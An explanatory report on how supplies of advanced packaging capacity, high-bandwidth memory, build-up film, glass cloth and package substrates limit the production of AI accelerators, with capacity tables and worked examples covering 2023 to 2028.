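# Materials and component supply as a limit on AI computing infrastructure

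## How AI hardware is assembled and when one material can limit it

AI computing infrastructure consists of the processors, memory, networks and buildings that companies use to train and run AI models. Its central component is the AI accelerator, a processor built for the arithmetic in those models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Turning a bare silicon disc into a working accelerator in a data centre takes half a dozen manufacturing steps. Several of these depend on materials little known outside the industry: a resin film, a glass cloth that barely expands when heated, and a crystal that emits light at the wavelengths optical fibres carry best. Some of these materials have run short since 2023. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research group that collects data on AI computing, chip production "scales only as fast as the slowest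 link". This is true, but it does not identify which link is slowest at a given time, or whether a slow link means fewer chips or only more expensive ones.

### From silicon wafer to data centre

Production begins with a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across, on which a factory (a "fab") prints many logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computation. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes nearly all the leading logic dies, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, produces. Each wafer provides dozens of usable accelerator dies. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the group's estimates of component use, puts the yield (the share of dies that pass testing) at 50 to 85 percent, with lower yields for large dies.

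Ordinary memory chips cannot supply data to such a die quickly enough, so accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked beside the logic die. The three firms that make it are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard memory, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The amount of HBM per accelerator has also risen, from 80 gigabytes on Nvidia's H100 to 288 on its B300.

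Advanced packaging joins logic dies and memory stacks. In TSMC's process, Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS), they sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring typically made of silicon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit the connections closely enough. TSMC dominates this step too, though NVIDIA also named Amkor and SPIL in a November 2026 press release as partners that are adding packaging capacity.

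The package substrate sits under the interposer and is a multilayer board that connects the interposer's tiny contacts to the coarser ones on a server's circuit board. Substrate makers add fine copper wiring layer by layer, with build-up film (ABF, named after the Japanese company Ajinomoto) as insulation between the layers. The core of the board contains glass cloth. Silicon has a low coefficient of thermal expansion (CTE), which is the fraction by which a material lengthens per degree of heating, in parts per million. A substrate with a much higher CTE bends as the package heats and cools, and larger packages bend more. To limit this bending, substrate makers use T-glass, a cloth that expands very little. A small group of firms, mostly in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, makes advanced substrates, including Ibiden, Unimicron, Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics. TechRadar's *First RAM, now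 circuit boards* reports that one company, Nittobo, controls roughly 90 percent of the T-glass used in these substrates.

The finished package goes onto a printed circuit board, which is made of layers of copper and laminate (resin reinforced with more glass cloth). Far more companies make boards than make anything described so far, but AI servers need unusual boards. The component maker Würth Elektronik, cited by TechRadar, estimates that they have three to five times as many layers as conventional designs. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn then mount the boards in racks with power supplies and cooling.

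Within a rack, copper cables can carry most of the traffic between accelerators. Over longer distances, signals travel as light through optical fibre, and a transceiver at each end of the link converts between electricity and light. Many of the lasers in these transceivers are made of indium phosphide (InP), a compound semiconductor, and another small group of specialised companies makes InP wafers and lasers. A newer design, co-packaged optics (CPO), moves the optical parts into the same package as the switch chip or accelerator.

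### The fixed-proportions rule

Nobody can make up for a missing memory stack with a second interposer. Economists call this production in fixed proportions, and it gives a simple rule for total output:

output = min (supply of each input / amount needed per unit)

The input with the smallest ratio is the binding constraint. More of any other input adds nothing.

This example uses invented round numbers for three inputs in one quarter. A logic wafer provides dies for 25 accelerators, a packaging wafer holds 15 packages, and each accelerator needs 200 gigabytes of HBM.

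| Input | Quarterly supply | Accelerators it allows | After packaging grows by half | After memory per accelerator rises to 300 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 60,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Packaging wafers | 60,000 | 900,000 | 1,350,000 | 1,350,000 |
| HBM | 240 million GB | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 | 800,000 |
| Output | | 900,000 | 1,200,000 | 800,000 |

In this example, packaging capacity limits output at first. Raising it by 50 percent increases output by only a third, because memory supply becomes the limit, and 10,000 of the 30,000 additional packaging wafers go unused. If the designer then releases a model with 50 percent more memory, output falls below its starting level even though no factory has lost capacity. Nvidia made an increase of this size between the B200, which has 192 gigabytes of HBM, and the B300, which has 288.

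When packaging fails, the factory scraps a good logic die and good memory along with the package, so Epoch AI divides by packaging yield in its formulas for all three inputs. A fall in that yield from 95 to 90 percent reduces output by about 5 percent, whichever input is short.

The formula does not depend on a part's price. Epoch AI groups the package substrate with power delivery and other minor parts in an "auxiliary" category, which it estimates at roughly $250 to $800 per chip. An H100 sold for $34,000. At that ratio, a buyer would pay several times the normal price for a substrate rather than go without, so a steep rise in the price of a cheap material does little to reduce demand from AI companies. Carmakers faced a similar problem in 2021, when cars worth tens of thousands of dollars sat unfinished because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars each. CNAS cites an estimate of $210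 billion for the industry's losses that year.

The rule holds only for a given design over a short period, and it describes an industry better than a company. Firms hold different contracts, so they can face different constraints. In late 2025 Microsoft still named energy as its main concern, while by early 2026 OpenAI's executives said their constraint had moved from power to chips.

### Fewer chips or dearer chips

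Whether a shortage cuts output depends largely on lead time, substitution, the share of supply that AI already takes, and stocks.

Lead time is the time from deciding to add capacity, or placing an order, to receiving usable output. On an existing production line, it is measured in weeks. Epoch AI places packaging about eight weeks before an accelerator ships and fabrication of the logic die about sixteen. (Its later methodology uses ten weeks for logic, counted from the finished wafer.) For a new fab, CNAS gives two to four years, sometimes longer. When TSMC announced an additional 3-nanometre fab in October 2026, it planned volume production for the first half of 2028 (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). Kinsus and Nvidia agreed in November 2026 that Kinsus would expand its substrate capacity for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and the additional capacity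 is targeted for the third quarter of 2028.

A component's lead time can also depend on the lead time of the machines used to make it. Unimicron's chairman, S.C. Chien, said in autumn 2026 that some key machines for making boards and substrates took 30 months to arrive. Wu (2026), in *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment*, had already identified equipment as the substrate bottleneck. Chien still saw materials as a problem, though, and warned that supplies of low-expansion glass cloth, copper-clad laminate and ABF could each fall about 20 percent short of demand in 2027.

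Demand can grow a lot during those waits. According to Epoch AI, the AI computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, a rate of more than sixfold in two years. Part of that growth comes from better chips, so the need for wafers and film grows more slowly. Even so, a maker that waits for orders before it starts building new capacity will fill them late.

Substitution can mean changing the supplier, the material or the design. Redesign is sometimes the quickest. In August 2026 the research firm TrendForce, in an item carried by I-Connect007, reported that tight memory supply had prompted Nvidia to reduce the amount of HBM in its planned Rubin Ultra. This lowered the amount needed per unit instead of raising supply. Changing supplier is slower because the buyer has to qualify the new material. The buyer tests samples, builds trial packages, heats and cools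 them repeatedly, and approves the material only when the results hold up over time. Buyers are cautious because if a cheap film or cloth fails inside a finished package, the expensive silicon on top of it is lost too.

The larger AI's share of supply, the less it can gain by outbidding other buyers. A buyer with 10 percent of a market can double its purchases if everyone else gives up a ninth of theirs, while a buyer with 90 percent can grow by only 11 percent even if it buys all the rest. In general, a buyer with share *s* can grow by at most a factor of 1/*s* before the industry has to add capacity. In 2024 and 2025, AI used a large share of HBM and advanced packaging but a small share of logic dies, so AI designers could outbid phone makers for existing logic production.

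The advantage doesn't last. If capacity stays flat, a buyer that starts with 10 percent of the market and doubles its purchases every year will take all of it in a little over three years. Outbidding others doesn't always work either. CNAS notes that long-term contracts lock up much of the capacity, and that TSMC reserves some for steady customers such as Apple even at lower prices. When outbidding does work, other buyers face shortages. In late 2026, PC makers including HP and Dell were struggling to find circuit boards for the next year's models, although they expected to ship fewer machines.

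Inventories usually delay a shortage only briefly. Nvidia's balance sheet in January 2026 showed $21.4 billion of inventory, but most of it was unfinished or finished products and only $3.8 billion was raw material. Epoch AI attributes about three quarters of the inventory to data-centre GPUs and about half of the GPU raw material to HBM. Applied to the raw material, these shares imply about $1.4 billion of memory, or roughly three weeks of Nvidia's average use in 2025. The assumptions are rough, but even twice as much memory would last only weeks, and lead times are years long.

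### Why makers expand cautiously

Even with buyers this eager, suppliers hesitate to expand because many of them have done so before and regretted it. During the chip shortage that followed the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, customers placed duplicate orders to be sure of getting enough, manufacturers expanded to match, and some of the demand turned out not to be real.

Double-ordering makes demand look larger than it is. A customer that needs 100 units and fears rationing may order 100 from each of two suppliers, which together receive orders for 200. If they build capacity for 200, half of it sits idle once the customer receives one order and cancels the other. Each supplier sees only its own order book, so it cannot easily tell a real order from a precautionary one.

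Memory makers have the worst history of gluts. CNAS counts more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and three main ones today, the rest having gone bankrupt or been absorbed after a series of gluts. The survivors are cautious. Capital spending by TSMC and the major memory manufacturers was lower in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as spending on AI chips took off. In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said of AI demand, "I'm also very nervous about it." *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026) reports that the company has since sent teams to the United States to check on power supply and data-centre construction. TSMC also said that its capacity had historically grown by only mid-to-high single-digit percentages a year. By June 2026 Wei's tone had shifted, and *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) quotes Wei telling reporters, "We are trying not to become the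 bottleneck."

Qualification adds to the risk for newcomers. A new maker of glass cloth, for example, has to pay for a plant before waiting for approvals that may never come, or that may come just as the established maker's new furnaces start up. The established maker knows this, so it has less reason to add capacity quickly.

Suppliers are more willing to commit capacity when someone else takes the risk. In July 2026, *Samsung struggles to secure AI chip substrates, report says* (Wang, 2026) described substrate makers that reportedly wanted purchase guarantees or advance payments before they would allocate capacity. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's production lines and lithography machines. Nvidia has gone furthest. In October 2026, *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reported deals with six suppliers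 covering substrates, packaging, testing and optical engines, with the extra supply due from 2027 through 2028. A month later, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) put the company's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Such deals reduce the supplier's risk, and they also reduce double-ordering because a prepaid order is much harder to cancel than an ordinary one, but they do not shorten the time it takes to build a plant.

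### Reduced, delayed or only dearer

A shortage can reduce the computing capacity that companies build, delay it, or only make it more expensive. Buyers' complaints don't show which of these happened, because buyers complain in all three cases. Sellers also gain from talk of scarcity, and Acer's chairman, Jason Chen, has accused memory makers of exploiting it. Telling these effects apart requires a comparison with what would have happened without the shortage, and the fixed-proportions rule helps with this. In the example above, unlimited packaging would have raised output from 900,000 accelerators to 1.2 million but no further, so the packaging shortage reduced output by 300,000. If those accelerators would then have sat in a warehouse waiting for electricity, the loss of usable computing capacity was smaller.

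A delay is hard to distinguish from a reduction while it is happening. When quarterly additions double every nine months, a three-month slip in the whole schedule leaves each quarter's additions about a fifth lower than they would have been. Observers see a reduction at the time, and only later growth shows whether the industry caught up.

Such comparisons usually count H100-equivalents rather than accelerators, because a new accelerator can do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

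Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy, and two of its weaknesses matter for materials. It excludes memory, so an accelerator that ships with less HBM because of a shortage counts the same, even if it runs large models more slowly. The sales data also count chips when they are delivered and ready to install, so a shortage of lasers or circuit boards that left finished accelerators unused until the rest of their data centre was ready would not reduce the total.

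## The shortage of advanced packaging capacity from 2023 to 2025

The first serious shortage of the current AI boom was in advanced packaging. CNAS identifies it as a binding constraint on AI chip production in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. TSMC has since raised its CoWoS packaging capacity about ninefold, more than most forecasters expected, but in autumn 2026 its customers still could not get all they wanted.

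### From interposer to finished package

TSMC first makes the interposer by etching deep holes into a 300-millimetre silicon wafer, filling them with copper and printing layers of fine wiring over them. The copper-filled holes, called through-silicon vias, will later connect the wiring on top to the package substrate below. An interposer carries signals but does no computing, so TSMC can make it on older machines.

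The process is called "chip-on-wafer" because the wafer stays whole during the next steps. Machines place logic dies and memory stacks on each interposer and solder them to it with tens of thousands of microbumps spaced a few hundredths of a millimetre apart. Resin fills the gaps under and around the dies. TSMC then grinds the back of the wafer until the copper shows, adds larger solder bumps there and saws the wafer into separate units.

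In the last stage, each unit is mounted on its package substrate, covered with a metal lid that spreads heat, and given a final test. Outside firms that specialise in assembly and testing, known as OSATs, often do this work.

A fault this late is expensive. Manufacturers test the dies and memory beforehand, but those tests cannot reveal a bump that will fail to join or a crack that will open during grinding, and manufacturers cannot economically unsolder and reuse a memory stack. If a package has two logic dies and eight memory stacks, and each of the ten attachments succeeds 99.5 percent of the time, about 95 percent of packages survive (0.995¹⁰). In the others, a single bad joint ruins nine good parts. Epoch AI estimates that an H200, the successor to Nvidia's H100, costs $3,480 to make, and that a packaging wafer for it costs $12,000. With about 30 packages on the wafer, packaging costs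 roughly $400 per chip, and one failure can destroy parts worth several times that.

### Silicon interposers and silicon bridges

The process described above is CoWoS-S, in which the interposer is a single piece of silicon. Large interposers are difficult to make this way. A lithography machine can expose only about 858 mm² at a time, an area known as one reticle, so TSMC has to stitch several exposures together to make a larger one. A large, thin sheet of silicon also cracks easily.

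CoWoS-L replaces most of the silicon in the interposer with a resin layer that carries coarser copper wiring. TSMC embeds small silicon bridges in the resin only where two dies meet and need dense connections. Because the bridges are small, a wafer provides many of them, and a defect ruins one bridge instead of a whole interposer. But the mix of resin, copper and silicon bends more easily as it heats.

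Nvidia adopted CoWoS-L for Blackwell, the successor to Hopper that joins two large logic dies in one package. Early yields were poor. According to Epoch AI, a change to a mask (the stencil for one of the printed layers) solved the problem by late 2024. In its model, Epoch AI still assumes slightly lower yields for CoWoS-L than the 95 to 99 percent it uses for CoWoS-S. TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* gives a 98 percent yield for the largest CoWoS package now in mass production, which covers 5.5 reticles.

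CoWoS-S and CoWoS-L draw on partly different capacity. By mid-2025, the packaging shortage was limited to CoWoS-L, which Blackwell used, while stocks of CoWoS-S built up.

### How many packages fit on a wafer

Estimates of packaging capacity are given in wafers, and the number of accelerators per wafer depends heavily on package size. Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, has a logic die of 814 mm². Its interposer holds that die and six memory stacks of about 121 mm² each, so it must be larger than the 814 mm² that some accounts give. The parts cover about 1,540 mm² before any gaps between them, so 40 by 40 mm is a reasonable minimum size for the interposer.

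If the outer 3 millimetres of the wafer are unusable, the remaining circle has an area of about 67,900 mm², enough for 42 interposers of 1,600 mm² each. Fewer fit in practice because a saw cuts in straight lines and any rectangle that crosses the rim is lost. The last column below counts whole rectangles on a regular grid and ignores the width of the saw cuts.

| Interposer | Area (mm²) | By area alone | Whole interposers on a grid |
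|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 40 mm | 1,600 | 42 | 32 |
| 40 × 80 mm | 3,200 | 21 | 14 |
| Square, 5.5 reticles | 4,719 | 14 | 9 |
| Square, 14 reticles | 12,012 | 5 | 2 |

Doubling an interposer's area at least halves the number that fit on a wafer, and the loss at the rim reduces it slightly further, from 32 to 14. TrendForce reports that TSMC plans to offer a 14-reticle interposer in 2028, with room for 20 memory stacks. At that size, much of the wafer is wasted. Four square interposers would cover only about 70 percent of the wafer's area, but they do not fit on it.

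TSMC's wafer capacity grew by nearly 90 percent during 2025, but if every customer had moved from the first package size in the table to the second over that year, the number of packages would have fallen by 18 percent. The number of packaged logic dies would still have risen by more than 60 percent, because each larger package holds two. HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026) reports that larger packages with more memory also reduce the machines' hourly output and take longer to test.

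### The capacity record

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity. The usual figures come from analysts and equipment suppliers and are for capacity at the end of each year.

| End of year | Wafers per month | Growth, from midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2026 (expected) | 120,000–140,000 | 1.9 times |

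The first three rows come from Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, which marks the 2025 figure as an estimate. Epoch AI uses the same figures. The last row comes from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (June 2026). AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gave 130,000 in September.

TSMC's own growth figure provides one check on these estimates. In May 2026 the company said that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027, or about 19-fold over five years. Reports from July onwards put 2027 capacity at 200,000 wafers a month or more, which implies roughly 10,500 a month in 2022, a believable starting point. The estimates may be off in any single year, but the overall growth rate looks right.

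Forecasts of CoWoS capacity for the end of 2026 were mostly too low. In May 2024, *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026* (Shilov, 2024) reported the company's plan at the time, which would have raised capacity from its end-2023 level to about 60,000 wafers. By December, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) gave a figure of 90,000, and Nenni's range was 90,000 to 110,000. In June 2025, the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES forecast slightly less, at 88,000. It expected capacity to grow only 26 percent during 2026 because it thought that shipments of Nvidia's high-end GPUs would slow and that US export rules would cut sales to China. It also considered a shortage in 2026 fairly unlikely. The September 2026 estimate is almost 50 percent higher than the DIGITIMES forecast, and the shortage continues.

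DIGITIMES was wrong about demand. Nothing in its reasoning suggests that TSMC could not have built more packaging capacity, and TSMC built more once the orders came.

### How TSMC and its partners added capacity

TSMC reacted within months of the first shortage. In 2023 it announced that it would more than double capacity by the end of 2024, and going by the midpoints above, it exceeded that target by a fair margin.

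Packaging lines are easier to add than logic fabs. According to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026), this is because a leading-edge fab depends on extreme ultraviolet machines that cost more than $150 million each, while CoWoS needs none. CoWoS equipment also arrives fairly soon after it is ordered. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives waits of at least seven to nine months, and HardverFokusz.hu gives six to eight. In October 2024, the hardware site TechPowerUp reported that TSMC had already placed its machine orders for 2026.

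Buildings take longer, so TSMC saved time by buying a factory in Tainan from Innolux, a maker of display panels. It planned to start small-scale packaging there by the end of 2025. A second new plant, in Zhunan, received its occupancy permit in December 2024, and a third was under construction in Chiayi. DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026) cited suppliers in July 2026 as saying that crews were working around the clock on nearly all of TSMC's new plants. By October, according to 张, the company had almost 25 construction projects under way worldwide, including logic fabs as well as packaging plants.

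The assembly companies SPIL and Amkor took some of the orders that TSMC could not fill. Investors cited by TrendForce expected such partners to add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, which would bring the industry's total close to 200,000. TSMC has also begun to buy interposers from other companies. Taipei Times' *GlobalFoundries rallies after US$2bn TSMC deal* (2026) describes a five-year contract under which GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer, will make silicon interposers in New York. Production will not start to ramp up until the first half of 2028.

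### What stayed short

The worst of the shortage ended in the spring of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used 99 percent of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of that year and 83 percent in the second. In May 2026, CNAS quoted the research firm SemiAnalysis as calling packaging "tight but easing" while memory and logic wafers became the more severe constraints.

People closer to the packaging business were more concerned about supply. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) maintains that CoWoS has been in short supply continuously since 2023. Two months later, in June, the investors estimated that supply was about 20 percent short of demand and that the gap would shrink to 10 percent by the end of the year. In July, TSMC's C.C. Wei still described capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely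 tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, 2026). Wei was answering a question about a competitor's technology, so the remark was partly a sales pitch, but Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) found the same shortage in September.

Google is the clearest case of a company that seems to have lost chips to the packaging shortage. CNAS cites a report that industry analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from four million AI chips to three million because of limited CoWoS capacity. Both figures are outside forecasts rather than plans Google announced. TrendForce attributes the shortfall to Google securing critical components late, whereas Nvidia anticipated the shortage and reserved wafers, packaging and materials early.

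If TSMC's lines were full, the packages that Google did not get went to another designer, most likely Nvidia, so Google's loss is not evidence that the world's output fell by a million chips. The shortage also reduced total output, but that reduction is harder to see because it consists of orders that nobody could place.

CoWoS prices may now also rise by 20 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (27 October 2026), though TSMC had not confirmed this. Such an increase would hardly deter buyers. Epoch AI prices a CoWoS-L wafer at $17,000, so at 14 packages per wafer the increase would add about $240 per accelerator.

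### Ways round CoWoS

A designer can also do without an interposer wafer by using Intel's EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge), which sets small silicon bridges into cavities in the package substrate. The dies sit directly on the substrate and straddle the bridges. The newer EMIB-T, which TechPowerUp covered in 2025, allows packages of 120 by 120 millimetres with more than 20 bridges and up to 12 memory stacks. TrendForce sees EMIB gaining customers, helped by Intel's factories in the United States.

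AMD's elevated fanout bridge instead sits on top of an ordinary substrate, so the substrate maker does not have to cut cavities. AMD used the method in its MI250X accelerator in 2021 and is now expanding its use alongside CoWoS. According to Borecraft's *AMD scales bridge packaging to route around TSMC's CoWoS bottleneck*, a summary of trade reports, the method is appealing because outside assembly firms can do the work on types of production line they already run. AMD has committed more than $10 billion to suppliers in Taiwan, partly to support this expansion. Both methods reduce demand for interposers but still need large package substrates, which were sold out by 2026.

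Panel-level packaging replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel, which wastes far less material at the edges. A square panel 300 millimetres on a side would hold four of the 14-reticle interposers, while a wafer holds two. Larger panels gain much more, and TechPowerUp's figure of over five times the usable area corresponds to a panel about 600 millimetres on a side. TSMC calls its version CoPoS (Chip-on-Panel-on-Substrate). The company is hurrying to introduce it, according to *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen, 2026), but almost every machine that handles round wafers must be replaced with one that handles panels. TrendForce expects pilot production in mid-2027 and full production in 2028 or 2029, with Nvidia's Feynman generation as the first user.

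Switching to another packaging method could not have eased the shortage in 2023, because designers usually fix a chip's layout one to three years before production. A switch helps the next generation of chips at the earliest.

### How fast capacity could catch up

The shortage eased in spring 2025, about two years after it began. That is quick for this industry, but conditions were favourable. TSMC could get machines in under a year, could buy a spare factory, and did not need extreme ultraviolet lithography. HardverFokusz.hu reports that a new packaging plant takes three years to reach full output, so a company that began building one at the start of the shortage would not have reached full output before it eased.

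A fivefold increase in capacity in two years did not end the shortage, because demand grew too. In May 2026 TSMC projected that demand for AI accelerator wafers would rise 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or about 82 percent a year. Its packaging capacity has been growing at almost exactly that rate. When supply and demand grow equally fast, the percentage gap between them stays the same. If capacity is 20 percent below demand and demand grows by 60 percent in a year, capacity would have to double that year to close the gap.

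In 2027, an increase from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month would raise capacity by 54 percent. That would close a 10 percent gap if demand for packaging grew by less than 39 percent during the year. If demand grew by 82 percent again, the gap would widen to about 24 percent, unless outside firms and the alternatives to CoWoS grew fast enough to cover the difference.

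## Build-up film and package substrates

Every unit that leaves a CoWoS line needs a package substrate, so each increase in packaging capacity raises demand for substrates. Substrates have been short since the first half of 2026, and most forecasters expect the shortage to last through 2028. An earlier shortage, from 2020 to 2022, ended in a glut, which helps explain why substrate makers were slow to expand when AI demand rose sharply.

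### How a substrate is built

A substrate maker starts with the core, a stiff sheet of resin roughly a millimetre thick, reinforced with glass cloth (T-glass in the largest packages). The maker drills thousands of holes through the core, plates them with copper to connect the two faces, then plugs them with resin. Makers work on panels about half a metre on a side, each with room for many substrates.

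The fine wiring goes on both sides of the core, one layer at a time:

1. A press applies build-up film under heat and vacuum, so that the resin flows around the copper below without trapping bubbles. An oven then hardens it.
2. A laser burns holes about 50 micrometres wide through the film, down to the copper.
3. Chemical baths clean the holes, roughen the surface slightly and deposit a very thin coat of copper.
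4. The maker covers this coat with a light-sensitive resist and uses light to open channels in it where the wires will run. Electroplating fills the channels and the laser-drilled holes with copper.
5. The maker strips off the resist and etches away the thin copper between the wires.

The maker then repeats the cycle with a new sheet of film. The maker builds up both sides together because a board with more layers on one side would bend as it cooled. After the last layer, the maker adds a protective coating and solder contacts, cuts up the panel and tests each substrate.

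The film's requirements conflict. It has to flow into narrow gaps during pressing, yet set flat enough for the next layer. A rough surface helps copper stay attached through repeated heating, but it also makes fast signals lose more energy in the copper. The film should also expand about as much as copper when heated. Plain epoxy expands three or four times as much, so the film contains fine silica particles. More silica reduces the expansion but makes the film more brittle and less able to flow.

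Substrate makers used to coat their boards with liquid insulation, which dried slowly and collected bubbles and dust. Wu and Mochizuki (2021) report in *Shares of this obscure chip component supplier have surged by over 1200%* that Intel pioneered substrates made with film in the late 1990s as it developed more powerful processors. The film came from Ajinomoto, a food company best known for monosodium glutamate. Its work on amino acids had led it into epoxy resins and hardeners.

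Ajinomoto still supplies nearly all build-up film. Substrate makers tuned their lasers, baths and ovens to it, and a maker that switches to a rival film has to retune them and qualify its products again. Switching would save little, since film is a minor part of a chip's cost. For many years the market was also too small to attract much competition.

Trade reports often use "ABF" for both the film and the substrates made with it. Reports that ABF capacity is sold out usually refer to substrate factories, which can be full even if Ajinomoto has spare film.

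### Why larger packages need so much more capacity

The amount of film in a package is roughly its area multiplied by the number of film layers. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, estimates that an advanced AI chip uses about ten times as much film as a traditional PC chip. It also expects substrates to exceed 100 by 100 millimetres and layer counts to rise from more than 20 to more than 40.

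Yield losses make the increase larger. They compound over layers as they do over the attachments in a CoWoS package. If each layer succeeds with probability *p*, a share *pⁿ* of substrates with *n* layers is good. At 99 percent per layer, 92 percent of substrates with 8 layers are good, but only 74 percent of those with 30 layers. A larger area also lowers *p*, because a layer with four times the area has four times as many places where a speck of dust can break a wire.

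The sizes, layer counts and defect rate in this example are invented, though the first two columns match Counterpoint's tenfold ratio. One layer of a 40-millimetre substrate succeeds 99.8 percent of the time, and the failure rate rises in proportion to the layer's area. Each pass through the production line adds one layer to each side of a panel with a usable area of 500 by 500 millimetres.

| | PC processor | AI accelerator | Larger accelerator |
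|---|---|---|---|
| Substrate size | 40 × 40 mm | 80 × 80 mm | 100 × 100 mm |
| Film layers, both sides together | 8 | 20 | 30 |
| Film per substrate | 128 cm² | 1,280 cm² | 3,000 cm² |
| Substrates per panel | 144 | 36 | 25 |
| Chance that one layer is good | 99.8% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Substrates with every layer good | 98% | 85% | 69% |
| Film per good substrate | 130 cm² | 1,502 cm² | 4,367 cm² |
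| Line passes per 1,000 good substrates | 28 | 326 | 873 |

A good AI substrate takes nearly 12 times as much film and factory time as a good PC substrate. The step from the smaller accelerator substrate (second column) to the larger one (third column) matters more for the current shortage. It multiplies the factory time per good substrate by 2.7, so a plant that made a million of the smaller substrates a year could make only about 370,000 of the larger ones. Inspection after each layer can find faults early, but a faulty substrate usually has to go through the remaining steps anyway because it shares its panel with good ones.

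Newer substrate designs can fail in more ways. Evertiq's *Nvidia and Samsung Electro-Mechanics co-invest in ABF substrate capacity* (2026) explains that manufacturers increasingly embed capacitors in the substrate to suppress electrical noise. Counterpoint notes that one defective embedded component means scrapping the whole package. It also expects Intel's EMIB-T, an alternative to CoWoS, to make substrates more complex. Designers who switch to EMIB-T to avoid the queue for interposers therefore put more load on substrate factories.

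### The shortage of 2020 to 2022 and the glut that followed

Wu and Mochizuki write that substrate sales surged with the internet boom of the early 2000s, fell when smartphones began to replace PCs, and recovered around 2018 as networks moved to 5G. The slumps had cost substrate makers money, so they were reluctant to invest heavily. When people working from home during the pandemic bought more PCs and cloud companies bought more servers, the makers had little spare capacity.

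The substrate shortage also affected chip companies. Broadcom reportedly told customers in 2021 that the wait for its main router chips would rise from 63 weeks to 70 because of missing substrates. Intel warned that revenue from PC chips would fall in the next quarter, partly for the same reason. Wu and Mochizuki put the cost of the substrate at between about 50 cents and just over $20 per chip.

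People familiar with the matter expected at the time that supply would stay tight until at least 2025, and Unimicron said customers had already taken most of its capacity up to that year. Citigroup's analysts forecast that supply would grow 16 percent a year through 2024 and demand 18 to 19 percent. If supply and demand were balanced in 2021, those rates would have left supply only 5 to 7 percent short by 2024, a gap small enough for a modest fall in demand to erase.

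Demand for substrates fell in 2022. Households and offices had bought the computers they needed, PC sales dropped for two years, and chip companies used up their stocks before ordering more substrates. New production lines were starting up at the same time. Nan Ya, one of Taiwan's three leading makers, had planned to have 40 percent more capacity in 2023 than in 2020. Factories ran below capacity, and companies postponed further expansion. AI accelerators were already selling well, but they used too small a share of all substrates to make up for the drop in PC sales.

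Expansion did not resume in earnest until 2026. In June of that year, Wang (2026) reported in *AMD opens EFB front beyond CoWoS, putting Taiwan substrate trio in play* that Unimicron, Kinsus and Nan Ya were restarting it now that they could see orders two to three years ahead.

### The shortage of 2026

Counterpoint had forecast a 20 percent gap between supply and demand because no new factories would open before 2027. It expected prices to rise 3 to 5 percent a quarter in the first half of 2026. The market moved into shortage during those months, according to DIGITIMES's *AI客戶不只搶料、更要搶產能 ABF載板缺口看至2028* (2026). Prices later rose faster than forecast. Stock analysts cited in 三立新聞網's *供需吃緊加持！「ABF大廠」 Q4毛利率有望衝上33% 目標價上看1280元* (2026) put the increase at 20 percent in the fourth quarter. They attributed it to more expensive raw materials and scarce glass cloth, and noted that demand from ordinary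 servers was also rising.

Buyers responded with longer contracts. *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* (Wang, 2026) reported that by August, Nvidia, AMD and the large cloud companies had reserved capacity through 2028 and were pressing suppliers to plan for 2029 and 2030.

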